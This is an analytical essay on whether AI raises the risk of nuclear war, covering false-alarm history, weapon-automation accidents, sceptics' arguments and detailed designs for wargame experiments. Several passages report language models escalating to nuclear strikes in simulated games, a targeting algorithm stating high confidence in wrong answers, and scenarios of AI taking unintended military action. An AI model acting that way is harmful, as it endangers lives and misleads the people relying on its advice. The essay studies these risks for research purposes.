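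Petrov's reasons are more informative than the fact that he was right. He distrusted the satellites partly because they were new and had produced false alarms before. The system's designers were proud that a computer made the assessment instead of a person, but the operators knew how poor the system was. Better software could remove this doubt. Suppose an old system gives ten false alarms a year and officers believe one in 1,000 of them, while a new one gives one false alarm every ten years and officers believe one in ten. Officers would believe a false alarm about once a century with either system, so the danger from false alarms would be the same even though the new system is a hundred times more reliable. Real figures might be better or worse, but we can't tell which from the software's error rate alone.

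Petrov also thought that a real attack would involve more missiles. That reasoning would have failed in 1979, when the NORAD display showed hundreds. The American officers rejected that alarm because they could check it against satellites and radars that did not depend on the faulty display. Software that merges all the sensors into one assessment could remove that check, unless operators can still see the separate readings. In the story of the drone and the radar, State A's officers have lost one of their sensors just when they most need it to check the next warning.

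The Soviet practice of waiting for explosions before retaliating may not protect anyone in future. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch against Russia among the conditions for nuclear use. Podvig thinks this may be partly meant to keep an attacker guessing, and that actual procedures may have changed little. But a real move to launch on warning would make every false alarm more dangerous, with or without AI.

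### Automation failures outside nuclear command

Accidents with conventional weapons show what happens when people act on a mistaken identification, but they do not all support the same conclusion. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, reported that it was descending towards them. More attention to the system might have saved the airliner, although writers often cite the case as an example of too much trust in a computer.

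The Patriot accidents of 2003 are much closer to the feared case, in which people trust a machine too much. The system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired. Days later, another Patriot unit shot down an American fighter after the system reported a ballistic missile. Both crews had very little time to act, and the system had given them definite but wrong information.

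Both cases are relevant to an early step in a crisis, such as State A's air defences shooting down one of State B's aircraft. Neither involved a decision about nuclear weapons or an enemy that could retaliate with them.

The most recent case people cite is the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children during the war that began on 28 February 2026. Maven, Palantir's targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during that war. Newsweek's *How Trump’s Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) relays press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly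 ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The strike, the deaths and the use of Maven in the campaign are established, but the software's contribution to the choice of this target is not. If the cause was an old database entry that nobody had updated, human planners working without AI could have made the same mistake, though they would perhaps not have been working at a rate of 1,000 targets a day. To show that AI was responsible, investigators would need to establish what the system displayed about the school, who checked that information, and how long they had to check it.

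## The argument that the risk is overstated

No publicly known near miss involved modern AI, and some researchers think the fear is greater than the evidence justifies. Their case usually combines four claims: that the supposed routes from AI to nuclear war are implausible, that governments will keep humans in charge of launching nuclear weapons, that AI will make crises safer by giving leaders better information, and that research and news coverage favour alarming results. Each claim could be true without the others, and some have much better evidence.

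### Six routes to war

*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), by Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak of RAND, describes four ways AI could give leaders a motive for war and two ways it could cause one by mistake. AI could give leaders a motive if it made their state strong enough to expect to gain from aggression, made them afraid enough to attack before a rival gains an advantage, reduced the casualties and financial cost of war, or caused so much upheaval at home that they looked for an enemy abroad. A war could start by mistake if an AI system took military action that nobody intended, or gave leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

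Burdette and colleagues think these routes are unlikely to lead directly to a major war, because leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them and nuclear deterrence discourages aggression. They think institutions, human oversight and crisis-management arrangements reduce the risk further.

This is a reasonable argument about how wars start, and it matters for nuclear risk because a major conventional war is probably the most likely path to nuclear use. But it is less reassuring about a war that has already begun. Players used nuclear weapons in more than half of the CSIS and MIT games about a war over Taiwan. The argument also relies on deterrence, and one of the main fears about AI is that it will weaken deterrence by finding the missiles and submarines needed for retaliation.

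Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, answers that fear in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He points out that an attacker would have to track all the mobile launchers at once while the enemy tried to hide them. Small underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly. Even watching the chokepoints that British and Chinese submarines must pass through would take so many sensors that better algorithms alone would not be enough.

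Horowitz also thinks that many warnings assume armed forces will act foolishly. Militaries test their systems and want them to work, and leaders want to keep control of escalation. That is true, but these incentives don't always prevent failures. The army that fielded the Patriot missile system presumably wanted it to work, and the system still shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

He is more reassuring about some states than others. He expects most governments to avoid putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, but calls Russia a large exception because President Putin spoke in 2018 of developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone. He also thinks states less sure of their ability to retaliate, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted by automation. The sceptical case is therefore strongest for the United States, where most of the research comes from.

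The war in Ukraine provides a little evidence for this argument. Trinkunas and Lin note that cyber operations, military satellites and hypersonic missiles have not so far led to nuclear escalation there. But no two nuclear powers have fought each other directly in that war, and Trinkunas and Lin describe the contributors to their essay collection, including Horowitz, as collectively pessimistic about the short to medium term.

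### If the technology is overhyped

Herbert Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) documents how often American officials and contractors oversell new weapons. Lin quotes an army secretary who said in 1966 that engineers had solved all the major problems of a missile-defence system. The United States opened a single site for a later version in 1975 and shut it within months. The navy spent about $500 million over 15 years on an electromagnetic gun that its supporters called revolutionary, then cancelled it in 2021. Lin blames wishful thinking, a military culture that dislikes doubters, and programme managers who have to compete for money.

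This history supports only part of the sceptics' case. If AI works less well than its sellers promise, submarines are safer from it, but false warnings become more likely, and officials who believed the promises will be slower to question those warnings. Lin gives an example from the Pentagon's Project Maven. Developers had trained a target-recognition algorithm on images of a single missile seen from an angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, and it reported 90 per cent confidence in its wrong answers.

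Overrated weapons can also make nuclear war more likely. In the early 1970s the United States began putting several independently aimed warheads on each missile, and its leaders expected the advantage to last a generation. The Soviet Union soon did the same with larger missiles. Each country could then destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, which gave both a reason to strike first.

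Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) warns of significant risks, some of them inherent in machine learning. The essay on optimism also cites Amara's Law, the observation that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. If that holds for AI, warnings about the next few years may be exaggerated and warnings about later decades too mild.

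### A human in charge of the launch

The best supported of the four claims is that people will continue to decide whether to launch. The commentary in AI Frontiers points to an American defence law for 2025 that calls for a human in the loop, and to the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. It also argues that self-interest makes these promises credible, because political leaders dislike giving up important decisions. It says a democratic leader who proposed giving up this one would probably lose office, and an authoritarian leader trusts nobody else with such power.

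Armed forces also have less use for AI in nuclear operations. They want it for repeatedly finding and striking moving targets, whereas nuclear war plans mostly cover large targets chosen in advance. The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the military published the requests, and a government might well keep work on nuclear command out of public tenders.

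The political taboo may also be weaker than the commentary implies. In a series for the Army War College's War Room, Hill and Gerras (2026) discuss whether an AI programmed to minimise human risk could make more compassionate decisions than a leader who merely takes its advice. An official told Politico that the administration supported human control of nuclear weapons, but a promise of human control also needs procedures to carry it out. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that the Pentagon seemed to have no standing guidance on AI in nuclear command.

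Even if every government keeps its promise of human control over launch, that would block only part of one of RAND's six routes, an accidental launch by a machine. In the drone and radar scenario, State A's president could personally approve every nuclear order, and AI could still have flown the drone, blamed State B and shot down one of B's aircraft before the president had to decide anything.

The American nuclear policy of 2022 promised to keep people involved in every step essential to advising the president on nuclear use or carrying out the president's orders. But those people may not check much of what an automated system tells them. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that systems that lighten people's mental load also encourage them to hand over their judgement. Horowitz cites experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick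 in which people monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it. Trained warning officers might do better, but the result is a good reason to test human oversight before treating it as a safeguard.

The second half of the AI Frontiers commentary accepts much of this. It describes three ways AI could make humans more likely to start a nuclear war: an arms race, misperception, and manoeuvring missiles that could leave leaders less than ten minutes to respond.

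### Better information, but for whom?

CSIS argues that writers on escalation often ignore how better information can calm a crisis. Restraint becomes harder the less each side knows about the other's strength and resolve, so software that reduces this uncertainty should help. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) adds that AI could strengthen deterrence by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces harder to destroy.

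Lin describes software, already in use, that applies machine learning to images from American missile-warning satellites. With it, the satellites can detect fainter launches earlier and track them for longer. The extra sensitivity reduces the danger only if false alarms don't also increase, and Lin gives no figures for false alarms.

Some players in the CSIS games went further and argued that, because wars are rare, an algorithm trained on past events should seldom mistake extra surveillance flights for the start of one. But a warning system would have to learn from simulated attacks, as Horowitz notes, so engineers would decide how often war appeared in its training data. Other players worried that an attack on a rival's communications would leave the rival's algorithms with outdated information and make their advice worse. If so, the benefit would shrink just as the fighting began.

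Information that reassures one government can frighten another. If State A can see all of State B's launchers, A has less reason to fear a surprise attack, but B has more.

Leo Keay's commentary for RUSI is mainly about a different use of AI, which is to study crises before they happen. Keay's simulated crises included a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war in 2035. A side tended to turn to nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the regional war, well before its survival as a state was at stake. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and clear victories were rare.

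Keay reports that tabletop exercises and political-military analysis led to similar conclusions. This agreement is limited support, because the material Keay gave the model included lessons from wargames. The simulations explore when leaders might use nuclear weapons, and the results are not reassuring. They also don't test the title's claim that AI will not start a nuclear war.

### Does the research favour alarm?

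CSIS urges the national security community to stop worrying about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and other "threat inflation". It also argues that researchers had explored the dangers of AI only through literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames, and had not tested them. That criticism was largely fair in 2023, but an untested danger may still be real. CSIS itself found no difference in perceived nuclear risk, but its study had only 29 players, too few to offer much reassurance.

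Showing that the literature is biased would require comparing the studies that researchers proposed or completed with those that were funded or published. Neither CSIS nor AI Frontiers makes this comparison or cites anyone who has. The AI Frontiers commentary lists organisations that have paid for research on AI and nuclear war, including the American defence and energy departments, Anthropic, RAND and the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The list shows that money is available, but not that it goes to alarming findings. The Carnegie Corporation also helped to fund the CSIS study and Horowitz's essay, and RAND employs Burdette and colleagues.

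Publication bias could still exist. Suppose AI advice does not affect how aggressive players are, and 40 teams test whether it does. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about one team will find a significant increase by chance and about one a significant decrease. If only the increase is published, the literature will consist of one alarming study. The real literature is less lopsided, since CSIS published its null result and Schwartz and Horowitz reported that automation did not make Putin's threat more credible to MPs. It is unknown how many null results went unpublished.

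The evidence that the press exaggerates is better, though it consists of examples. *AI could lead to a nuclear war by 2040, US think-tank warns*, by Browne, reported on Geist and Lohn's workshops, whose participants also described how AI could make nuclear war less likely. In February 2026 a New York Post headline described AI models as more willing to start a nuclear war than their "human counterparts". AI Frontiers calls the headline accurate, but it was based on Payne's study, in which no humans played the matches. The title of the RUSI commentary misleads in the other direction.

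### Old games, new machines

Between 2018 and 2023, players in games about AI had to imagine systems much weaker than those officials can use in 2026. Even specialists misjudged how fast AI would improve. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers expected, on average, that it would be about 45 years before an algorithm could do mathematical research, with answers ranging from about 15 to almost 85 years. AI systems were doing such research within nine years.

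Some warnings from those years are therefore dated. For example, RAND's 2020 warning that machines would misread signals applies less to current language models. But the reassuring results are dated too, because people who now use AI at work every day might not share the distrust that players showed in the Institute for Security and Technology's 2023 exercise.

Better AI could make a crisis safer or more dangerous, depending partly on how much people trust it. In Horowitz's account, people often trust a new technology too much at first. After it disappoints them, they may trust it too little, even while it improves, and their expectations match what it can do only with experience. Too little trust is also dangerous, for example if officers ignore software that has correctly identified an alarm as false. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when governments are keen enough to deploy a system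 whose safety problems nobody has solved.

Software capabilities change within months, but the way people behave when they are losing a war probably changes much more slowly. Horowitz's doubts about tracking submarines rest partly on the limits of batteries and sensors, so they should stay valid longer than most judgements about algorithms. He accepts, though, that the risk would grow if batteries and sensors improved faster than expected.

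### Facts and the burden of proof

Much of the dispute is about facts that researchers could in principle establish, such as how often warning systems raise false alarms, how often officers accept bad advice, and whether software can track a launcher long enough for it to be destroyed. Horowitz sets out both sides and writes that there is no empirical evidence yet to decide between them.

Some of the disagreement disappears when people use numbers. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* gives a rare explicit estimate, one researcher's guess that AI makes nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30 per cent more likely. If the chance would otherwise be 10 per cent, AI would raise it to 13 per cent. Someone who says that AI probably won't cause a nuclear war and someone who finds three extra percentage points terrifying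 could both accept those figures.

The remaining disagreement is about who has to prove their case. CSIS wants the government to start building applications that help officials handle information in a crisis, because nobody has tested the fears. Nobody has tested whether those applications are safe either, so a more cautious reader would wait. More data would help both sides, but the choice also depends on how bad it would be to build unsafe applications or to delay useful ones.

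Suppose a new warning system adds one in 10,000 to the chance of a war that would kill 100 million people. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, which is reason enough to reject the system if its only benefit is a cheaper control room. This argument for precaution works even though the probability is tiny, so it is not evidence that the probability is high. The same reasoning can also favour the system. If it also lowered the chance of such a war by two in 10,000 by catching false alarms, rejecting it would mean 10,000 more deaths on average.

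The burden of proof can reasonably differ from one use of AI to another. Lin sees benefits in using AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance, where most mistakes would do little harm. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how crises escalate, but thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Warning software and crisis advice are harder cases, because a government that waits for proof that they are safe may rely on something worse in the meantime.

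## Designing studies that could settle more

Sceptics and pessimists disagree partly about facts that nobody has measured, and an experiment can usually measure only one of them. For the story of the drone and the radar, a good first question is whether unclear attribution makes leaders escalate more when time is short. RAND's 2025 sessions on a cyberattack of unclear origin can't be used to test this, because every team had nearly the same evidence and the same two hours.

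### One game in four versions

A two-by-two experimental wargame varies two factors and runs every combination of them. This design follows the game that Schneider and colleagues used to study cyber weapons, in which teams wrote a plan and had no live opponent.

Each team of five plays State A's cabinet. State B has already invaded a border province and mobilised its nuclear forces when a drone destroys one of A's early-warning radars. Researchers randomly assign each team clear or unclear evidence about who sent the drone, and a deadline of ten or sixty minutes. In the clear version, intercepted orders prove that B sent it. In the unclear version, the evidence also fits a third country or a malfunction. B sent the drone in both versions. If the clear evidence pointed to a third country instead, teams might spare B because it was innocent, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect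 of uncertainty.

Teams given ten minutes and teams given an hour should all read the brief before the clock starts, or the ten-minute teams will know less. All teams should also get the same explanation for their deadline, so that those with a short one don't infer that an attack is coming. No new evidence should arrive during the hour. Otherwise the study couldn't separate the effect of more time from the effect of more information, just as it is unclear whether time or information mattered in Kennedy's extra days in 1962.

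Every team can question a working AI adviser about who sent the drone. Beforehand, the researchers test it on several hundred invented attacks whose senders they know. If it identifies the right sender in 70 per cent of the unclear cases, a team that treats its answer as certain is trusting it too much. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which a model's decisions changed when someone reworded a crisis prompt or ran the same prompt again. The researchers should therefore give teams that see the same version of the evidence the same opening assessment from the adviser, and record all its later output to the players.

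Before the discussion starts, players should also write down privately what they would do. In Schneider and colleagues' game, one player reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of government for wanting to use nuclear weapons. Comparing the private answers with the final plan would show whether a ten-minute deadline weakens the group's ability to restrain a member in this way.

### How many teams

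In the more dangerous scenario of Schneider and colleagues' game, 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons. Suppose an attack of unclear origin doubles that to 18 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, researchers would need about 226 teams facing an attack of clear origin and 226 facing one of unclear origin, or 452 in all. At five players a team, that is 2,260 people. Schneider and colleagues took about two years to run 115 teams, so at their pace the experiment would take about eight years.

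Even 452 teams may not be enough, because that figure is for the average effect of unclear evidence across both deadlines, while the question was whether the effect is larger when time is short. Statisticians call this difference between effects an interaction, and it is usually harder to detect. Gelman (2023) shows in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that the sample required depends heavily on how large the interaction is compared with the average effect.

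In each row of this table, unclear evidence raises nuclear use from 9 to 18 per cent on average. The rows differ in how much of the rise comes from the teams with ten minutes.

| Nuclear use with sixty minutes, clear → unclear | Nuclear use with ten minutes, clear → unclear | Teams needed to detect the interaction | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% → 9% | 9% → 27% | About 430 | 2,150 |
| 9% → 13.5% | 9% → 22.5% | About 1,760 | 8,800 |
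| 9% → 15.75% | 9% → 20.25% | About 7,100 | 35,500 |

The planned 452 teams are enough only in the first row, where unclear evidence has no effect on teams with an hour. In the last row, the study would have about a one-in-ten chance of detecting the interaction. Gelman adds that if a study this weak gets a significant result, its estimate will on average be more than three times too large.

The 9 per cent baseline could also be wrong, since nearly all the teams it comes from had a cyber weapon that the new game leaves out. If the true baseline were 2 per cent, detecting a doubling to 4 per cent would take about 2,280 teams, even for the average effect. Researchers should run a pilot of perhaps 50 teams before they commit to nuclear use as their main outcome.

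### Writing down the predictions

Preregistration means publishing the predictions, main outcome, sample size and analysis plan before the first game. It matters particularly for interactions, because researchers can nearly always find one. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, suggests that researchers found many published interactions only after failing to get the result they expected, for example by splitting the sample at the median age of the participants' fathers. Researchers can split wargame players in many ways too, including by rank, nationality, age and experience with AI.

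The researchers could register the prediction that unclear evidence raises the share of teams using nuclear weapons by more under a ten-minute deadline than under a sixty-minute one. They should test the difference between those two increases directly. As Data Colada warns, a significant effect at one deadline but not the other would not establish that difference, and with 113 teams in each version, that pattern could easily arise by chance.

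The researchers should also register what result would count against the prediction. They might agree to abandon it if the 95 per cent confidence interval rules out an interaction larger than five percentage points. Ruling that out would take thousands of teams, and it is better to learn this before the study than to report an inconclusive null result afterwards.

### Coders who don't know the condition

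Letchford and colleagues prefer records like a tick beside "nuclear attack" on a form, which leaves little room for interpretation. But plans also contain sentences that a coder has to classify. The coder may have to decide, for example, whether a vague plan to let lower-ranking commanders retaliate counts as delegating launch authority.

Coders who know that a team had only ten minutes may read its plan as more reckless. If a tenth of the plans are ambiguous, and a coder counts every ambiguous plan as escalation for the ten-minute teams and none for the others, this bias alone would create a ten-point difference, which is larger than the nine-point effect the study is designed to detect.

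Two coders should therefore read each plan independently without knowing the team's condition, after someone else has removed phrases that reveal it, such as "we have no time" or "since B's guilt is proven". Some clues will survive, so the coders should also guess each team's condition. If they guess right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed and readers should put more weight on the ticked boxes.

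### Counting alerts instead of nuclear strikes

A study needs far fewer teams if its main outcome is a step short of nuclear use, such as a nuclear alert. In Schneider and colleagues' milder scenario, 33 per cent of teams put their nuclear forces on alert. Detecting a doubling to 66 per cent takes about 35 teams at each of a factor's two levels, or 70 teams and 350 people in total. About 260 teams would be enough to detect the interaction if alerts doubled only among teams with both unclear evidence and ten minutes, whereas the same pattern in nuclear use would take about 1,500.

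The saving depends on a large effect. Detecting a rise in alerts of only nine points, from 33 to 42 per cent, would take about 900 teams, twice as many as detecting the same rise in nuclear use. In the severe scenario, 81 per cent of teams went on alert, which leaves little room for an increase. A study of alerts therefore needs a milder crisis than a study of nuclear use, so one game may not suit both.

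A study could also measure whether teams plan to delegate launch authority, but Schneider and colleagues did not report how many teams planned to, so researchers would need a pilot to calculate a sample size.

Studies that measure these more common outcomes would not capture the last step to nuclear war. In the severe scenario, at most about one in nine of the teams that went on alert also used nuclear weapons, and a government may raise its alert level to prevent an attack. A finding that short deadlines double how often teams go on alert would be useful, but it would not show that they double nuclear use.

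### A control group without AI

The four versions all include the AI adviser, so they can't show what difference it makes. Rautenbach recommends experimental games that compare play with and without AI decision support. Researchers could give half the teams in each version human analysts instead of the AI, making eight versions. The same 452 teams would be enough to detect an average rise from 9 to 18 per cent caused by the AI. But each version would have only about 56 teams, too few to learn much about how the AI's effect changes with the deadline.

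If the human analysts in the games without AI deliver the same words at the same moment as the software would, the comparison shows whether players trust a machine differently. If the analysts instead work at their own speed and make their own mistakes, the comparison shows the effect of replacing them with software. A government deciding whether to buy the software needs the second comparison, although it can't show whether speed, accuracy or trust caused the difference.

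### Officials and players from other nuclear states

Giving officials and other players the same game would help to show whether experience matters, but researchers will have trouble recruiting enough officials. A study with 40 teams of officials and 400 other teams could reliably detect a gap in nuclear alerts only if it were about 22 percentage points or larger, and it could reveal very little about nuclear use. But it could show whether officials respond in roughly the same direction as everyone else, which would help researchers judge how far to trust results from players who cost less to recruit.

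Studies should also vary the nationality of players. Schneider and colleagues ran their game in Argentina, Norway and Thailand as well as the United States, but 71 per cent of their players were American. A better sample would include Chinese, Indian, Pakistani and Russian players, probably scholars and retired officers, since serving officials may not get permission. Using invented countries helps, because players don't have to reveal what their own governments would do. Researchers could also let one person decide in some teams and require a committee vote in others, to reflect how different nuclear states authorise a launch.

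Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that some language models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. A Chinese team and an American team using the same model as an adviser could therefore get different advice. Researchers would have to test the adviser separately in each language, and perhaps give every team the same assessment, translated into its own language.

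### Rivals who agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and state in advance which results would support each side. This makes it harder for the losing side to dismiss the study as badly designed. It may also reduce the influence of funders, which Reddie's *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming* lists as a weakness of traditional wargames.

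One suitable dispute is over why language models escalate in nuclear games. Payne attributes the escalation to the models, Panda and Reddie to the training texts, and League and Dawson to the goals set in the games. League and Dawson propose three studies, in order of priority.

The most urgent study League and Dawson propose would use one fixed version of one model in one scenario. Runs would vary in whether the model describes its moves freely or picks from a menu, and in whether it is given a goal or chooses its own. League and Dawson think a few hundred runs would be enough, which seems right if the differences are as large as those in their own games and Payne's.

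This would show whether goals or menus matter, but it could not separate the other two explanations, because the model and its training texts would be the same in every run. Even if nuclear use appeared only when the game set a goal, Panda and Reddie could reply that the goal leads the model to draw on aggressive texts. To test that, researchers would have to train otherwise similar models on different mixtures of texts, some with more about compromise. The three camps should agree on this before anyone runs the first game.

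The next proposed study would test when models repeat history instead of reasoning. Researchers would start with a faithful historical scenario and change it step by step until the model no longer repeated what really happened. They could also vary how much information they give the model about the state of the game.

Their last and most expensive proposal is to repeat the work on several models. If the results differed too much, researchers could draw conclusions about individual models but few about language models in general. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. It tested how small changes in a simulation affect its results, using four families of models. When models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other instead of against a fixed opponent, the effect of changing a player's described personality grew in three families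 and shrank in the fourth.

League and Dawson would prefer to store models locally, because a company could update its model halfway through a study, but locally stored models may be older or weaker than the ones officials use. League and Dawson also want access to classified information and senior leaders, which few institutions can offer.

### Before a simulation reaches a minister

Armed forces are already using language models in wargames, before these results are available. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames, reports that military organisations use the models in open-ended games, where players describe their actions in ordinary language. It calls for more research on the safety of such systems and on how to explain their output.

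Glenn Matlin and Mark Riedl, who co-wrote the paper, have since demanded an auditable safety case before anyone uses games with language models to inform policy. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries where failures can kill people have used such arguments for decades.

In the drone and radar scenario, a safety case might have to support the claim that a simulation is good enough to help a minister choose between two response plans. The evidence would include the exact model and prompts, the results with reworded prompts and other models, comparisons with human players, and a list of questions the simulation cannot be used to answer. An outside auditor could rerun the games and look for a wording that reverses the result. If the preferred plan changed whenever someone renamed the two countries, the minister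 should not rely on the simulation.

Similarly, *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that simulations of whole societies should not inform consequential decisions without clear limits on how people build, validate and use them, and calls for reports on their development and deployment.

Such requirements can't guarantee a correct answer, since no one can check a simulated nuclear war against a real one. They also do harm if officials respond by relying on unaudited intuition instead. Still, it seems reasonable to ask for more documentation from model simulations than from human wargames, because wargame players can explain what they were thinking, while a thousand runs of a model can produce a percentage that nobody involved can explain.

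### Forecasts that the world will mark

Forecasts of intermediate events are much easier to check than forecasts of nuclear war. Researchers could ask forecasters whether a nuclear state will blame another for a drone attack within 48 hours, whether it will strike back before publishing any evidence, or whether it will announce a higher nuclear alert.

Suppose one forecaster gives each of 40 such events a 20 per cent chance, another gives each a 5 per cent chance, and two of the events happen. If the events are independent, this result is about 43 times as likely under the second forecaster's figures. Ten years without a nuclear attack provided far less evidence about the forecasts in Senator Lugar's 2005 survey.

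Success in predicting the events means little unless they are steps towards nuclear use. Even then, a forecaster who knows how often governments blame each other may be no better than others at predicting what a president does next. Asking for conditional forecasts would help a little. If a forecaster expects retaliation in half of the cases where a government blames a rival, enough cases may occur within a few years to check that.

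### Records of real exercises

Armed forces regularly rehearse crises with real officers, equipment and procedures, which no university can match. A study by IDA, an American defence research institute, shows both the value and the danger of using records of these exercises. The United States held only nine nuclear exercises between 1961 and 1970. American intelligence observed that in every case the Warsaw Pact's exercises crossed the nuclear threshold at the same point as NATO's, most often within the first two days of fighting.

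This may not mean that both alliances expected to use nuclear weapons early, because the people who plan an exercise usually decide when the nuclear phase begins so that they can practise it. Soviet planners also studied a NATO exercise to obtain data for their own, so the two sides' exercises were not independent. The records are therefore better evidence about plans and training than about what leaders would have chosen.

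For AI, the most useful records would be the software's own logs, which could show when a system identified an attacker, who checked the identification, how long the check took and whether anyone overruled it. An armed force that is introducing a decision-support system could use it in a randomly chosen half of its exercises for a year. This would be a randomised experiment with the people who will use the system, and it would cost little beyond the exercises already planned. Outsiders would probably see only a summary, so an independent group with security clearance should check the analysis.

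### What would still be out of reach

Researchers can make players tired, rushed and uncomfortable, but they cannot make them believe that their families may be dead in half an hour, and doing so would be unethical. Comparing calm players with stressed ones would show which way moderate stress shifts decisions, but applying the result to a real president would require assuming that terror shifts them in the same direction.

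When a government's system is secret, a public study has to use a stand-in, which may be more accurate or easier to question than the real one. Researchers with clearance could test the real system, but nobody else could repeat their work, and they would still not have the rival's system.

None of these designs can measure the true rate of nuclear war. An experiment might show that an AI adviser doubles the chance that a team uses nuclear weapons. If the same were true of real leaders, the rate could rise from one crisis in 1,000 to two in 1,000, or from one in ten to two in ten. There have been too few real crises to tell which. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.5 per cent without AI and 1 per cent with it. Detecting that difference by observation alone, with the usual 80 per cent power, would take about 4,700 years without AI and another 4,700 with it, and about 70 nuclear wars would be expected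 in that time.
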